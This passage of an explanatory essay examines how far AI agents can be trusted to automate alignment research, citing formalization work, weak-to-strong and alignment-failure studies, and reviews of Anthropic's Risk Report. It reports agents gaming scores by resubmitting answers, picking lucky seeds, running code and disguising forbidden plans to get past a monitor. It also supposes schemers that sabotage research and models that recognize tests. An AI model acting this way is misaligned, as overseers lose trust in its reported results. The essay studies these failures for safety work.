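Two separate lines would account for only about 2%, so the crossing makes good settings much more common. Singular learning theory relates this kind of geometry to generalization, which is how well a model does on new data. Its main results describe an idealized learner that weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the data. Real neural networks adjust their settings step by step and may not end up where the idealized learner would.

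According to Clark, a Resolution researcher and several agents began the formalization by writing a readable outline, then a 112-page plan that closely followed the published literature and divided the proof into small steps. One agent managed the plan and assigned others to do mathematics on paper, write Lean and check that the work was on track. The formalization took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated usage cost of $135,000, or about 22 cents a line.

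The team has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. It hopes that understanding the theory better will let researchers shape how models learn, an approach it calls patterning. If that worked, developers might be able to predict whether a model that learned to be honest in one setting would stay honest in another. So far the agents have formalized a known theorem, and the safety benefits are still hypothetical.

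The comparison with mathematics is as fair as possible here because the task was mathematics. Researchers also have a good chance of finding out if the theory describes real networks badly, since they can train small networks and compare the results with its predictions. The dangerous case would be a theory that passes these tests but fails on large networks that nobody has built yet.

### Agents working toward a score

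In experimental alignment research, a score can do part of the work that Lean does in mathematics. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The problem resembles that of people who have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. A small model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The score measures how much of the resulting loss in accuracy a method recovers:

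score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the small teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 65% with the teacher's labels, it has closed 5 points of the 20-point gap, so the score is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different research direction, and they shared findings and code. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and did worse.

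The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

| What the agents did | Why the score rose |
| --- | --- |
| Changed one answer at a time and resubmitted | The change in the score revealed the correct answer |
| Trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built on it | The model had been lucky on the test questions |
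| In mathematics, chose the most common answer to each problem | The most common answer is often right, whatever the teacher thinks |
| In coding, wrote tests and ran the programs | The tests showed which programs worked |
| In coding, grouped programs by the model that wrote them | Some models write correct programs more often |

Patching these loopholes led the agents to find new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

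The first trick can't explain most of the 0.97. The agents used it on the five answers they were least sure of. In a test of 1,000 questions with the 20-point gap from the example above, five more correct answers would add only 0.025 to the score. Picking lucky seeds could add more. The researchers acknowledge that, because submissions were unlimited, their test set had in effect become part of the agents' development process.

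Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the initial predictions it relied on were much less accurate. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's own training systems to try another leading method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too crude, so the method might do better with more work.

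The coding shortcuts show what an undetected error in this research could look like. An agent might report a reliable way for weak supervisors to train strong models, when the method had obtained the answers by running the code. It would do well on any test that allows the same shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in their mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder test questions they had set aside. The method that ran the code would fail once people tried to use it to supervise a system whose answers they couldn't obtain any other way.

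### Ten alignment failures

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, made gaming harder. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They tried to fix each problem in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

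Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent described its proposed training method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its account afterwards. Monitoring models read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data, copied a stronger model's answers or didn't match the paper. The agent, which never saw the test questions, then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate evaluator.

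On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator measured the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven gains. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero, even though both average 60%.

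According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains mostly held in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another and a judge scores the conversation. They also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

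Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, and if 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of about 3 points, the highest would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct contest.

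The agents cheated less successfully than in the earlier study. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and another review by Claude confirmed them. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, so the true rate could be higher, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

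### Whether a better score means a better-aligned model

In the same study, Petri scores tended to improve as benchmark scores did, which would be unlikely if the agents had only learned to pass the benchmarks. But when the agents had just one benchmark to work on, their gains didn't generalize. In another test, agents had to propose methods that a judge considered novel. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse in the Petri audits. So methods with similar benchmark scores can produce models that behave differently.

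The training behind these gains may also have harmed other abilities in ways the study's check was too weak to detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and every winning method passed. But all ten winning models scored lower on a test of following instructions than they had before training, and on five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The check used only 200 test prompts, so it couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Several runs started from the same model, so the results weren't fully independent, but luck still seems an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues report these drops in an appendix and describe the check as ruling out a collapse rather than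 showing that ability is unchanged.

The paper version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and its abstract describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

In an experiment closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score itself, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

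Mathematics is a fair comparison for the part of alignment research in which a system makes many attempts and an automatic check scores each one, but a poor one for the last step, judging whether the check measures the right thing. For example, nobody has an exact definition of honesty to compare with a set of deception benchmarks.

Suppose an agent finds a training method that stops a model from lying when questioned directly. The model does better on the benchmarks and in the audits, which last at most five turns in the main experiments. Its developers then give it a week-long project, and it leaves a serious problem out of its final report. No benchmark covers this, so the method would still count as a success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harder failures may appear only during days of work, and that agents can't work on failures that have no benchmark.

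### Automating the checkable part first

Carlsmith proposes using the alignment research that people can check to make the rest safer to automate. His goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, possibly under human supervision. Jan Leike has called this a minimum viable product for alignment. Carlsmith thinks that building it is probably much easier than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and that human researchers alone may be too slow if AI development speeds up sharply.

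Under this plan, AI systems would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate roughly as they evaluate biology. They would then do a huge amount of work on how to evaluate research. Some of this work would help people judge a finished piece of research, for example with AI critics that point out its flaws. The rest would study the behaviour and internal workings of the AI systems that produce the research, to predict whether they do good work when nobody can check it. With better evaluation, people could begin to rely on AI systems for conceptual research.

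For instance, automated researchers could plant errors in thousands of arguments and measure how many more people find with an AI critic's help. In the earlier example, with a flaw rate of 30% and a detection rate of 40%, about 20% of the accepted papers were wrong. If critics raised the detection rate to 80%, that would fall to about 8%. The improvement would come entirely from experiments that people can check.

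But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones AI systems make themselves. If the critics didn't help with real errors, 20% of the accepted papers would still be wrong while the company believed only 8% were. Carlsmith also questions how far such help can go. It seems hard, for example, to get ordinary crowd workers to judge new work in string theory, however much AI assistance they have.

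As Bowkis and colleagues argue, judging what experiments imply about the next system is a fuzzy task, so the first step of the plan would already need some of the judgement that was supposed to come later. Empirical work therefore can't be finished and certified before anyone has to rely on conceptual work. This doesn't rule out the proposal, since an experiment on AI critics can be useful without an overall verdict on safety.

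Carlsmith accepts that the plan could also fail because of timing. AI systems may automate the work of making AI more capable before they become good at science in general, which would leave little time for alignment research. Alignment research is also a young field, so there are few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback.

Most of these worries apply to AI systems that are trying to help. A scheming system could do excellent mathematics and biology while withholding its best alignment research or sabotaging it. Carlsmith recognizes that this makes comparisons with other fields less useful. It affects every argument from mathematics, because we would expect a schemer with no reason to cheat on theorems to do honest work on them too. Detecting scheming is therefore among the first things Carlsmith wants automated empirical researchers to work on. People would still have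 to rule out scheming in those researchers by some other means, or check their work closely enough to use it anyway.

If the plan fails to produce a trustworthy AI researcher, it could still produce evidence of danger. If an experiment shows a model sabotaging research, that is convincing evidence even if nobody can prove that the next model is safe.

### Assessing a company's claim that its models are safe

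An overall safety claim combines experiments with a great deal of judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that severe, unknown misalignment across all kinds of situations is very unlikely. The seventh is that the company has considered the right threats.

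Anthropic gives four grounds for its claim about unknown misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says each ground makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that overall it is "very unlikely". This conclusion is reasonable if the grounds are mostly independent, but much less so if they share an assumption, as in the earlier example of ten papers. One possible shared assumption is that models do not recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that they may.

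Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, so AI systems are already contributing to this kind of judgement, in this case about their own trustworthiness.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they didn't change any conclusions while the company was reviewing it.

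Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

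That last admission matters most for the comparison with mathematics. To use invented numbers, suppose someone believes before the review that there is an 80% chance the risk is low, and that reviewers would agree with the company 95% of the time if it is. How much the reviewers' agreement should change the 80% estimate depends on how often they would also agree if the risk were higher.

| Chance that reviewers would agree even if the risk were higher | Probability that the risk is low, after they agree |
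| --- | --- |
| 70% | about 84% |
| 30% | about 93% |
| 5% | about 99% |
| 0% | 100% |

Lean's kernel is close to the last row, while reviewers who doubt they would notice a higher risk are closer to the first. Their agreement is still useful, but it shouldn't change anyone's view much.

More access can change what reviewers conclude. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold and that the report had understated the speedup.

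Outside review can also improve the argument itself. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the equivalent section in Anthropic's February report, the second of which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Referees' reports often improve mathematical papers in the same way, but referees can usually tell whether the revised proof works, while METR could say only how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

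Claims of this kind are therefore closer to a mathematician's forecast of whether an unproved conjecture is true than to a mathematical proof. But a later proof can settle the conjecture, while a safety claim may remain unsettled until something goes wrong.

The reviewers' agreement depended heavily on the models' limited abilities, so a more capable model would need a new argument even if its training and safeguards were the same.

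An undetected error in a risk assessment might not cause visible trouble at first. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency but recognizes most tests and behaves well in them. The company rates the risk as low, the reviewers agree, and the model works without incident for months because the situation that would trigger the tendency never arises. Even though the rating was wrong, the company can then cite those months in its next report as experience with earlier models, which is the first of its four grounds for thinking that unknown misalignment is unlikely.
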